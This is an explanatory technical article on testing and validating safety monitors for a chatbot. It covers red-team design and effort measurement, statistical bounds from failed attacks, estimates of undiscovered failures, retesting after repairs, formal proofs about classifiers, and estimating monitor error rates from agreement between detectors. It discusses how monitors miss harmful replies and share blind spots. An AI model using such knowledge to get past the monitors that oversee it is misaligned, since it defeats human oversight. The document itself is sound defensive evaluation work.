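*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete red-teaming exercise for a hypothetical AI developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers people with little expertise who want a chatbot's help in causing large-scale harm. The red team must be at least as capable as those people and have at least the same resources and information, so that its results don't overstate how well the safeguards work.

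Red-teamers come from two pools. Contractors with a record of getting past safeguards receive a wage and a bonus for success, and members of the public are paid only for successes. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer or gain from the product's release. Red-teamers can get bored and stop looking for new approaches, so the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

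The health authority would need a different mix of red-teamers, because its main worry is bad advice to ordinary residents. Native speakers of the new language and clinicians may find more of the relevant failures than security specialists. A clinician knows, for example, which symptoms a reply must not play down.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, since real attackers may put in far more effort. The team could know exactly how the safeguards work, or face looser thresholds than real users do. For example, if the authority's monitor flags scores of 50 or more, the red team could work against a copy that flags only scores of 60 or more. Any reply that gets past the live monitor would also get past the copy, so finding nothing against the copy is stronger evidence than finding nothing against the live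 monitor. The live monitor may still flag replies that get past the copy, so the authority has to rerun every success at 50 before counting it as a miss.

The same paper advises keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, because a red team that includes those people may share their blind spots. In a small organisation, one person often writes the policy, the monitor's instructions and the tests, so bringing in even one outsider could help.

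The authority must also choose between testing the whole service and testing the monitor alone. In a test of the whole service, the red-teamer writes to the chatbot, and an attempt succeeds only if the chatbot writes something harmful and the monitor misses it. This is more realistic, but many attempts will produce nothing harmful for the monitor to catch. If 500 attempts produce 60 harmful replies and the monitor flags them all, it has passed only 60 tests. To test the monitor alone, red-teamers write the replies themselves. They can then run many more tests, although some of their replies may be unlike anything the chatbot would write.

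### Measuring effort

A count of successful attacks means little unless the reader knows how much work they took. Clymer and colleagues therefore draw a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many harmful requests that person has got the chatbot to fulfil after a given time. When a red-teamer's account would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds the estimated time needed to get round the ban. The account stays open because a real ban would interrupt the search.

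The curves feed into a model of how far the safeguards deter people. Let r be the number of requests fulfilled, Q the number that a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the total time spent evading the safeguards for r requests. Then

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q),

where p_before and p_after are the chances of causing the harm after a given time without and with safeguards. For example, suppose someone needs 30 requests and would make three a day. Without safeguards this takes 10 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, the person reaches the same chance of success only after 30 days, and anyone who gives up earlier never reaches it.

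Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they say such a case is hard to make where a few requests can do great harm. That limits its use for the health authority, since one wrong dose can injure someone. The authority can still record how many hours each person spends before the first confirmed miss. If two of six people find nothing in 40 hours, it should record "more than 40 hours" for them, because leaving them out would make the monitor look weaker than it is.

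### Who confirms the harm

Red-teamers find replies that the monitor doesn't flag, but somebody still has to label those replies as harmful or harmless, though there are fewer to label. A red-teamer who earns money for each success has a reason to call a borderline reply harmful. The monitor can't be used to check the replies, and another language model may make the same mistakes. Automatic confirmation can be very unreliable. In one case, Moshood and colleagues found that only 19 of 312 apparent failures were real.

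Clymer and colleagues grade each submitted answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, where 1 means as helpful to the attacker as the answer from a version without safeguards. They consider three ways to run this:

- Red-teamers don't know the correct answer and lose points for wrong submissions. This is the most realistic option, because real attackers also lose time when they act on wrong information.
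- Red-teamers don't know the answer but can submit without penalty, up to once every five minutes. Clymer and colleagues choose this option, which Anthropic had used in a public bounty programme.
- Red-teamers know the answer in advance. This makes their task easiest, and it avoids the problem that some of them may have learned the answers in earlier rounds.

These options suit dangerous instructions, which either work or don't, but many of the health authority's cases need a clinician's judgement. The authority could ask two clinicians to independently read the claimed misses mixed with ordinary replies, without telling them which are which, because people who expect every text to be harmful may find harm in most of them.

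Suppose the team claims 80 misses. Both clinicians call 52 harmful, neither objects to 18, and they disagree about 10. The authority has 52 confirmed misses, and the true count could be as high as 62. If the clinicians find a reply dangerous but no rule forbids it, the authority should record a gap in its policy rather than a miss.

### What 500 failed attempts show

Now suppose that 500 attempts produce no success. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the p for which this chance is 5%:

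p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

At a 0.6% success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰). To bring the bound down to 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 failed attempts.

The bound also applies to the team's attempts rather than the service's traffic. If only 60 of the 500 attempts led to a harmful reply and the monitor flagged all 60, the upper bound on its miss rate for such replies is about 5%.

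Skilled red-teamers learn from each attempt, which violates the assumption that attempts are independent. Someone may fail 400 times while working out what the monitor misses, and then succeed nearly every time. The first 400 failures would have given an upper bound of about 0.7% on the success rate, but that bound would not apply after the discovery.

A tester can partly avoid this problem by counting people instead of attempts. If ten people work separately for 50 attempts each and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed within 50 attempts is 26%. This bound holds even if each person learns from earlier attempts, but it assumes that the ten are a fair sample of the people who matter and don't share findings. It is also much higher than the 0.6% bound from counting attempts, although the team did the same amount of work.

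### Estimating what nobody has found

Two separate teams can give a rough idea of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The method, capture-recapture, works like the estimate from planted errors, with the first team's findings in place of the planted errors. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, if each of N items is equally likely to turn up, two independent samples of n₁ and n₂ items with n₁₂ in common should satisfy

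n₁/N ≈ n₁₂/n₂, and therefore N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / n₁₂.

Suppose the authority's first team finds 30 kinds of failure and its second finds 24, with 12 in common. The formula gives 30 × 24 / 12 = 60 kinds in all. The teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 between them, so about 18 remain to be found.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 80 with 9 shared kinds instead of 12, and 48 with 15. The 95% interval from a standard formula is roughly 42 to 75, so the teams may have found almost all the kinds or little more than half of them.

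The estimate will be too low if both teams search in similar ways. If 100 kinds of failure exist but 40 occur only in a dialect that neither team speaks, the teams can find only the other 60. If the first team finds half of those and the second independently finds 40%, they will find 30 and 24, with about 12 in common. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is again 60. If the teams divide the work, with one looking at doses and the other at delayed care, they will share too few findings and the estimate will be too high.

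Someone who doesn't know which team found which failure should sort the failures into kinds, using rules written beforehand. Even a good estimate of the number of kinds does not give the monitor's miss rate, because one kind may account for most of the harm on live traffic and another may never occur there.

Software testers have a related method for a single search. A fuzzer can generate test inputs for months without anyone knowing how much remains to be found. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares this to surveying insects in a rainforest, where species that the ecologist has seen only once suggest how many others are still unseen. The probability that the next input reveals something new is approximately

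U = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. A species can be any distinct behaviour, such as a path through the program or a type of crash.

Suppose a program generates 2,000 test replies for the health monitor, and six kinds of failure each occur once. The chance that the next reply reveals a new kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%, so the tester can expect to need about 333 more replies to find one. This estimate covers only replies the generator can produce. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, which often can't generate inputs above a certain size or in an invalid format.

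### When the search learns

Böhme's formula assumes that the chance of hitting each species stays about the same during the search. Many fuzzers break this assumption by building on inputs that hit a new species. In one of his examples, a fuzzer had reached 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes, and extrapolation predicted 71.7% after fifteen. The actual figure was 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling.

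He found the estimates reasonably accurate overall in experiments on six programs. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that when a search learns as it runs, estimators designed for searches that don't learn substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable might need to search orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls to that level.

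The formula can also err in the other direction when one input reveals several new things. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an imaginary program in which the hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch. The program now has 1,021 elements that only one run has reached, so the formula gives 1,021/100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the runs that contain such an element instead gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, the paper's version of this count had about a fifth of the old formula's median error.

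A red team's long conversation can likewise reveal four new kinds of failure, so a tester applying the formula should count conversations rather than kinds. Counting conversations doesn't correct for what testers learn as they go. People change their approach much more abruptly than fuzzers do, and these software studies don't show that the improved estimates would work for human testers.

The health authority therefore shouldn't stop the search just because an estimate is low or a week has passed without a discovery, since the team may have run out of ideas. A sensible plan is to set a minimum number of hours in advance, then give some of the budget to new people who haven't seen the earlier findings. If they quickly find new kinds of failure, the search ended too early. If they don't, the authority can stop, but it should report the hours and the number of people with the result.

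### Retesting after a repair

After finding misses, the authority will want to repair the monitor, perhaps by changing its instructions or adding the missed replies to its training data. Rerunning the same replies is a poor test of the repair, because the monitor may have learned only to recognise them. The authority should set aside some confirmed misses for testing before the repair starts, and the people making the repair must not see them.

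Suppose the team has 40 confirmed misses in which a reply plays down a dangerous symptom. The authority uses 20 to repair the monitor and keeps 20 hidden. Rewrites of the same original reply must all go into the same half. The repaired monitor flags all 20 replies used in the repair but only 13 of the hidden ones. The result on the hidden replies, 65%, is the useful one, though with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 43% to 82%. Once the authority uses the hidden replies to plan another repair, it needs new ones for the next test.

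Hidden cases still come from the original search, so a new search should follow. When successful attacks are rare, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make several variations of one and give each to a different red-teamer, which shows more reliably how well the repair holds. They also keep red-team attempts out of the safeguards' training, except through the patching process the live service will use, because the safeguards could otherwise become good at stopping this team in particular.

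The repaired monitor may simply flag more replies of every kind, including harmless ones. A rise of half a percentage point in its false-alarm rate would add about 1,000 false alarms a month to the invented service, so the authority also has to rerun the monitor on its harmless replies.

A retest may be needed even if the authority changes nothing. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a model provider's update can alter a product's behaviour without changing the product's own code. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing the red-team exercise throughout deployment and fixing dangerous weaknesses within a month, although they call that deadline arbitrary.

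### A proof about toxic text

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' requests and a chatbot's replies, have gone through thousands of hours of red-teaming. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) describe such classifiers as strongly resilient in these tests, but object that red-teaming can rule out only the attacks somebody tried. They propose a mathematical proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

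Their method applies to monitors that turn a text into a long list of numbers x and then calculate a score

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ is a rising curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues take the lists for known harmful texts and draw a box around them, with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ in each direction. Because σ always rises, the lowest score anywhere in the box is

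σ(min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b).

If even this score is above the threshold, the monitor flags every text whose list falls inside the box, including texts nobody has written yet. Failed attacks cannot prove this, however many are tried.

Kezins and colleagues trained three monitors, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and none of them passed. They built the boxes from 10,000 toxic examples in ToxiGen and tried one large box and sets of smaller ones, with two thresholds. Every configuration contained a point that the monitor would not flag.

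Such a point may not correspond to any text. Suppose x has only two numbers, the score is σ(2x₁ − x₂) and the threshold is 0.5. Two harmful texts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both score 0.88, so the monitor flags them. But a box around them with sides parallel to the axes also has a corner at (1, 4), where the score is only 0.12, and there may be no text at that point. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the examples more closely, which reduces the empty space but doesn't eliminate it. They can't convert a failing point back into text.

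The monitors do miss real examples. The lowest scores among the 10,000 toxic texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below the thresholds. The large box contains those texts, so it had to fail. Running the monitors on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same weakness.

Some of these misses are debatable too. In one published example, the user makes a series of sexist statements and the chatbot replies with an irrelevant remark about news articles. A monitor that judges only the reply could reasonably pass it.

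The boxes also fit unseen text poorly. The large box for Llama contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%. GPT-2's box contained 83% of them, but also many harmless texts, which the monitor should not flag.

A second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic examples and calculates how much of each distribution the monitor would flag. The table compares this share with the recall on 100 labelled toxic texts, at the threshold that best separated those texts from 100 harmless ones.

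| Monitor | Flagged share of the fitted distribution | Recall on 100 toxic texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% |

The recall figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same texts. Even so, the differences for BERT and Llama are large enough to suggest that the fitted distributions describe real toxic texts badly. With a lower threshold of 0.13, the calculation gives BERT 100% coverage, although at least one of the 10,000 toxic texts scored 0.070.

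Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only the last step of the calculation, not the much larger part of the model that turns text into numbers. It also covers only the types of harm that appear in the examples. For the health authority, the more basic obstacle is that the method starts from thousands of texts already known to be harmful. If the authority had that many labelled replies in the new language, it could measure the miss rate directly.

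## Estimating error rates from other detectors

An operator that can't label replies can often still run several detectors on them. A detector is any program that classifies a reply as harmful or harmless, including the monitor under test. Good detectors agree more often than chance would explain, so their agreement gives some information about their error rates. Estimating those rates from agreement requires assumptions about how detectors make errors, and these assumptions often don't hold for language models.

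### What makes two detectors agree

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives the clearest version of the method. Each verdict is +1 if the detector flags the reply and −1 if it doesn't. Let v be the detector's recall minus its false-alarm rate, or equivalently 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A perfect detector has v = 1, and a coin toss has v = 0. A detector's average verdict is 2v higher on harmful replies than on harmless ones.

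The covariance of two detectors measures how much their verdicts rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their own means. Parisi and colleagues assume that the detectors' errors are independent given the truth: among harmful replies, knowing that one detector missed a reply doesn't help anyone predict whether another missed it, and the same holds for false alarms among harmless replies. The verdicts then move together only because both follow the truth. If p is the base rate, the covariance of detectors i and j is

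cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p) · 2vᵢ · 2vⱼ = (1 − b²) · vᵢ · vⱼ,

where b = 2p − 1 is the class imbalance, the share of harmful replies minus the share of harmless ones.

The operator can calculate the covariances from the verdicts alone. With three detectors there are three covariances and, if b is known, three unknown values of v. Multiplying two covariances and dividing by the third leaves only one unknown:

v₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / [c₂₃ · (1 − b²)].

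Suppose half the replies are harmful, so b = 0, and the covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then v₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so v₁ is 0.8 and the first detector's balanced accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the second detector and 0.7 for the third. With more than three detectors, Parisi and colleagues use the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix to find the v values that best fit all the covariances.

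An older approach, from Dawid and Skene (1979), starts by guessing the labels, usually by majority vote. It estimates each detector's error rates from those labels, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats. Parisi and colleagues point out that this can settle on a wrong answer if the first guess is poor, so they suggest starting from a vote that gives more weight to detectors with a higher v.

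All of these methods also have to assume that most detectors are better than chance. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) explains that swapping every true label and replacing every error rate with one minus that rate would leave the verdicts unchanged. For example, three detectors that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as three that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

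### From balanced accuracy to the miss rate

Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal how many harmful replies a monitor misses, since it mixes misses with false alarms. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed how to separate the two if the base rate is known. With m as the share of replies that the detector flags, their result amounts to

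- recall = m + (1 − p) · v
- false-alarm rate = m − p · v

The hypothetical health authority's monitor flags 1.079% of replies. If the authority knew that the base rate was 0.1% and had estimated v at 0.79, it would correctly calculate a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The base rate is usually unknown too, but Jaffe and colleagues can estimate it from three detectors at once. Let t be the average product of all three detectors' deviations from their means. If the errors of all three are jointly independent, which is a stronger requirement than independence in pairs, then

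t / √(c₁₂ · c₁₃ · c₂₃) = −2b / √(1 − b²).

The accuracies cancel out and only b remains. If we call the left side α, then b = −α / √(4 + α²). For example, if α is 1.5, then b is −1.5/2.5 = −0.6, so 20% of the replies are harmful. The method works because rare harm makes the deviations lopsided, with the detectors' outputs mostly slightly below their means together and occasionally far above them together.

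### Rare harm weakens the signal

The factor 1 − b² is 1 when half the replies are harmful, but about 0.04 when 1% are. All the covariances shrink by that factor, while the sampling noise shrinks much less. The table uses Parisi and colleagues' noise formula for the three detectors above, assuming each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies.

| Pair of detectors | Covariance at 50% harm | Covariance at 1% harm | Standard error at 1% harm, 1,000 replies |
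| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First and second | 0.480 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| First and third | 0.320 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Second and third | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.024 |

With 1,000 replies, 1% of them harmful, the noise in two of the three covariances is larger than the covariance itself, so the estimates would be worthless. To measure the weakest covariance with a standard error of 10%, the operator would need about 1,600 replies if 50% were harmful and about 620,000 if 1% were.

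Much of this noise comes from the detectors' high false-alarm rates of 10% to 30%. Suppose the invented authority has three monitors, each with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. At its base rate of 0.1%, each covariance is only 0.0025, but over a month's 200,000 replies the standard error is about 0.00024, or 10% of the covariance. That would be good enough for a rough estimate if the monitors' errors were independent.

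The authority could also strengthen the signal by choosing replies that are more likely to be harmful. If 5% of the replies in conversations about overdoses are harmful, 1 − b² rises from 0.004 to 0.19. The estimate then applies only to those conversations. The authority shouldn't choose replies because one of the monitors flagged them, since that makes the verdicts dependent. If every reply in the set has at least one flag, the third monitor must have flagged any reply that the other two passed.

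### When detectors make the same mistakes

Return to the three detectors at 50% harm, and suppose that the first two share a blind spot. The first is wrong on 10% of replies and the second on 20%, so with independent errors they would both be wrong on 2%. Suppose they are both wrong on 5%. Their individual accuracies haven't changed, but their covariance rises from 0.48 to 0.60, and the formula now gives these estimates:

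| Detector | True balanced accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| Second | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.835 |
| Third | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.679 |

The estimated error rates are too low for the two detectors that make the same mistakes and too high for the one that errs independently. An operator who chose detectors by these estimates would tend to keep the ones that share mistakes.

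The problem is much worse when harm is rare. If errors were independent, two of the authority's three monitors would both wrongly flag about 20 of the month's 200,000 replies. If they both wrongly flagged 60 instead, which is still only 3% of each monitor's false alarms, the authority would estimate a recall of 92% for these two monitors and 70% for the third, even if it knew the base rate. All three actually have a recall of 80%.

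Detectors can make the same mistakes without sharing code or training data, because some replies are harder to classify than others. Suppose half of the harmful replies are obvious and every detector catches them, while each detector catches 60% of the subtle half. Each detector then has a recall of 80%. If two detectors' errors on the subtle replies are independent, 16% of those replies, or 8% of all harmful replies, get past both. If their errors were independent across all harmful replies, only 4% would get past both.

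An operator can show how much this matters by recalculating the estimates with some assumed dependence. If the authority's covariances give an estimated recall of 80% for each monitor, but the authority can't rule out 40 extra shared false alarms in one pair, a monitor's true recall could be as low as 66% if it belongs to that pair, or as high as 97% if it doesn't.

### Warnings in the estimates

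Sometimes an impossible estimate shows that the independence assumption is false. If the authority's two monitors shared 10% of their false alarms, the formula would put their recall at 124%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses impossible estimates to reject groups of detectors that are too dependent.

Corrada-Emmanuel's method needs only eight counters, one for each combination of verdicts that three detectors can give. The shares of replies in the eight groups add up to 1, so only seven are independent. This matches the number of unknowns: the base rate of harmful replies, and each detector's accuracy on harmful and on harmless replies. Corrada-Emmanuel proves that if the detectors' errors in the sample are independent, the equations have exactly two solutions, one of which is correct. The operator chooses between them by assuming,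 for example, that the detectors are mostly right.

A wrong solution may contain a proportion below 0 or above 1, or the square root of a negative number. It may also contain an irrational number, such as the estimate of 0.947 above, which is exactly (1 + √0.8)/2. An irrational number can't be a true accuracy because a finite test has whole numbers of right and wrong verdicts. But chance alone will make errors slightly dependent in almost any real sample, so an irrational answer doesn't show whether the dependence is large enough to matter.

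Impossible proportions are a more serious warning, but they can be absent until the detectors share most of their mistakes. In the example at 50% harm, the first detector's estimate exceeds 1 only if the second detector repeats more than 87.5% of the first one's mistakes. Below that level, the estimate is believable but too high. Corrada-Emmanuel searched three public datasets for groups of nearly independent detectors, and some of the groups that passed his checks gave estimates within about 1% of the truth. He acknowledges that even slight dependence remains a problem.

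He also shows that majority voting gives no sign that its estimates are wrong. If an operator treats the majority verdict as the truth and counts how often each detector disagrees with it, the estimated error rates always lie between 0 and 1, however inaccurate they are.

A fourth detector provides a better check. With independent errors, three products of covariances must be equal:

c₁₂ · c₃₄ = c₁₃ · c₂₄ = c₁₄ · c₂₃.

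If the fourth detector in the example has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, all three products are 0.096. With the shared blind spot, the first product rises to 0.120 and the other two stay the same. This mismatch reveals a dependence between the first and second detectors or between the third and fourth, but it doesn't show which pair.

No such check works if every detector has the same blind spot. Parisi and colleagues analyse a related case, a "cartel" of detectors that predict some other target instead of the truth. If the cartel is a minority, the covariances no longer fit a single list of v values, so an operator can detect it. But if every detector belongs to the cartel, the covariances fit perfectly, and the method estimates how well the detectors predict the cartel's target.

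Such a cartel can form without anyone organising it. If all of the authority's monitors mainly react to alarming words, and their remaining errors are independent, the method will estimate how accurately they detect alarming words. Their estimated accuracy could be very high even if they all miss polite advice to stay at home with chest pain.

### Adding logical rules

Platanios and colleagues add a source of information that doesn't depend on agreement between detectors, namely the logical relations between categories in many classification tasks. In their main example, a system that learns facts about noun phrases, nothing can be both a city and an animal, and every cat is an animal. If one detector calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. Their method combines such rules with the detectors' agreement, and it estimated the detectors' accuracies to within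 a few percent on four real datasets.

A safety policy has similar relations between its categories. If one of the authority's monitors reports an overdose for a child and another reports that the same reply contains no medical advice, one of them is wrong. Checking for such contradictions could expose faults that agreement on a single category would hide. But the rules do little to reveal harmful replies that every monitor misses, because passing a reply in every category contradicts none of them.

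### Judges with different ideas of safety

Estimates from agreement also require the detectors to be judging the same thing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model judges do. Six judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's answers to 356 questions, in English and in translations into five other languages. Of the questions, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The judges assessed each answer on six criteria, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it was a refusal.

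The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. The ranges cover the six languages.

| Criterion and type of question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, regulated advice and decisions | 74% to 79% | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Safety, violence and crime | 90% to 92% | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Refusal, violence and crime | 95% to 97% | 0.89 to 0.93 |

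(The published rows for French and Farsi are identical for regulated advice, so one may be a copying error.)

When most verdicts are the same, judges can agree often by chance. Two judges who each independently call a random 88% of answers safe will agree on 79% of them on average. For regulated advice, the six judges agreed about as often as independent judges with the same rates of safe verdicts would. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the judges, gave every such answer the same safety verdict in all six languages. A detector that always gives the same verdict has zero covariance with every other detector.

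If typical covariances are close to zero, the formula divides one tiny number by another, and the results can be very unstable. The low agreement may also have little to do with accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges evidently applied a more lenient standard. This is a disagreement about policy, and no calculation can determine which standard is right.

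Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their six judges only whether each answer was safe. Judges may agree more if they all work from the same detailed policy, just as these six agreed more about refusals, which are easier to recognise. The health authority should therefore give its judges the same written rules and compare their verdicts on each rule. Higher agreement could still mean that the judges share mistakes, and the study could not rule this out because it had no human labels.

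### Majority votes as labels

Many teams skip the estimation and treat the majority verdict of several models as the reference label. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this carefully for *BabelSafe*, a test set in 13 language settings. They extracted safety rules from 17 regional regulatory sources and generated 51,000 queries and responses. Five models from different companies then judged whether each text broke its rule, and the researchers kept only the texts on which at least four models agreed.

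Zhao and colleagues checked the labels with native speakers, who judged 20 texts of each type in each language setting, with ten people per text. On average, 81.6% of individual judgements matched the models' label. Agreement was highest for simple queries, at 88.1%, and lowest for chatbot responses, at 72.6%. Individual people make mistakes too, so Zhao and colleagues also compared each response's label with the majority of its ten judgements. The two matched for 82.7% of the 260 responses, counting ties as mismatches, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 87%.

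The human majority did not support about 17% of the labels that survived the four-out-of-five rule, which is much worse than five independent judges should do. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the surviving labels would be wrong. Even at 70% accuracy, the share would be about 5.5%.

Shared errors among the models would explain this gap, but so would errors by the human judges, who were crowd workers without special expertise. The responses they judged were deliberately close to the limits of what the rules allow. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that near-unanimous agreement among five strong models doesn't reliably predict that people will agree with them.

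For someone validating a monitor, it matters greatly whether the monitor shares the labels' errors. Suppose that a monitor is wrong on 20% of a test set and the majority labels are wrong on 17%. With two possible verdicts, a monitor that makes the same mistake as the label appears to be right. The apparent error rate is therefore

20% + 17% − 2 × (share of texts on which both are wrong).

The monitor's apparent error rate is 3% if it repeats all of the labels' mistakes and 37% if it repeats none of them. For a monitor built from one of the labelling models, or trained on their verdicts, the rate is likely to be closer to 3%.

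Dropping texts on which the models disagree leaves mainly the clearer cases, as does dropping texts on which experts disagree. An operator who uses majority labels should report how many texts were dropped and have people read some of them. The operator should also exclude the monitor under test, and models closely related to it, from the vote.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Faulkner and colleagues take a different route with *CorrectGuard*. They train or prompt a second model, called a correctness model, to predict whether a monitor's verdict is right. It learns from labelled datasets from elsewhere, on which the researchers have run the monitor and recorded its mistakes. It then reads the unlabelled text along with the monitor's verdict and estimates

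c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ),

where x is the text, ŷ is the verdict and y is the unknown true label. This doesn't require independent errors among several detectors. It does require that the monitor's mistakes on the new texts resemble its mistakes on the old ones.

The researchers tested this on 13 public datasets that covered harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, hidden instructions and harmless text. They held out each dataset in turn and used only the other 12 to build the correctness model. The best versions gave GPT-5.4 an instruction and ten labelled examples. The gain in the table is the improvement over a program that always predicts "the verdict is right", which is correct exactly as often as the monitor.

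| Monitor | Monitor's accuracy | Correctness model's accuracy | Gain | Share of wrong verdicts found | Datasets with a gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 points | 72% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 points | 61% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 points | 62% | 9 of 13 |

The gains are large but uneven. The correctness model for Qwen3Guard outperformed the simple program on fewer than half of the datasets, and an operator with unlabelled traffic can't tell whether that traffic resembles the datasets that showed a gain. The two methods that helped Granite Guardian on 11 datasets made no difference on the remaining two, one of which was OpenOrca, a collection of harmless text. That is discouraging for live traffic, which is nearly all harmless.

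GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger model than the monitors, so much of the gain may come from its own judgment of the text rather than from learning how each monitor fails. If so, the correctness model is another detector with its own blind spots. Faulkner and colleagues report that different correctness models sometimes failed on the same cases, so agreement among them isn't strong evidence that they are right.

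Smaller correctness models helped less but provided probabilities, which the researchers couldn't get from GPT-5.4. Averaging these probabilities over all verdicts would give an estimate of the monitor's accuracy. But when the researchers grouped verdicts by predicted probability, even the best model's predictions typically differed by about 20 percentage points from the share of verdicts that were right. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is better at ranking verdicts by reliability than at estimating overall accuracy.

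The invented health authority would have an additional problem because its monitor is rarely wrong. In a month, 2,038 of the 200,000 verdicts are mistakes, or 1.0%. Suppose a correctness model flags 60% of the mistakes and only 5% of the correct verdicts. It will flag 1,223 wrong verdicts and 9,898 correct ones. If the authority counted every flagged verdict as a mistake, it would estimate an error rate of 5.6%.

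Ranking verdicts by reliability is still useful. Error rates across all verdicts were 33% to 44%. With the best ranking for each monitor, Faulkner and colleagues could accept 37.5% to 52.0% of the verdicts while keeping the error rate among them to 15%. The authority could send the verdicts ranked least reliable to a stronger judge or, where the contract allows it, to a person.

Some contracts don't even let another model read the text. For that case, the researchers replaced each text with a string of 3,072 binary digits that preserves some of its meaning, and added noise to protect privacy. The gains almost disappeared, falling to 0.9 points for Granite Guardian and 3.1 points for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Qwen3Guard's result was 0.5 points worse than assuming every verdict was right.

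### Making the judge prove that it knows

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes testing a judge by challenging it to show that it understands its labels. His No-Data Algorithm borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone proves that they know a secret by answering questions that they could hardly answer otherwise. It needs no reference labels, but it does need a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the label.

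For each text, the judge gives a label and writes a second text that should get the same label for the same reasons. A program called the verifier then picks one of two challenges at random:

- **Matching parts:** each relevant part of the original must have a counterpart in the new text that gets the same answer on every criterion, with compound criteria split into their components.
- **Matching results:** the new text as a whole must get the same list of answers as the original.

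Suppose the invented authority's rubric asks whether a reply recommends more than the permitted dose and whether it discourages the user from seeing a doctor. The judge reads "Take 12,000 mg a day. There's no need to call a doctor" and labels it harmful. It then writes "Three doses of 4,000 mg a day are fine. Don't bother the clinic with this." Under the first challenge, the verifier looks for counterparts to the sentences about the dose and the doctor. Under the second, it checks that both replies get "yes" on both criteria.

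The judge must write its text before it learns which challenge it will face. The test of that text ends in failure if the judge fails a challenge, and in success if it passes r rounds. The share of all texts whose tests succeed measures how far to trust the judge.

According to de Wynter's proof, a judge that doesn't know the labels passes r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ. He argues that such a judge can prepare for one challenge but not both. He multiplies a 1/2 chance for the choice of challenge by a 1/2 chance of a lucky answer to get 1/4 per round. For the three rounds in his experiments, the probability is 1.6%.

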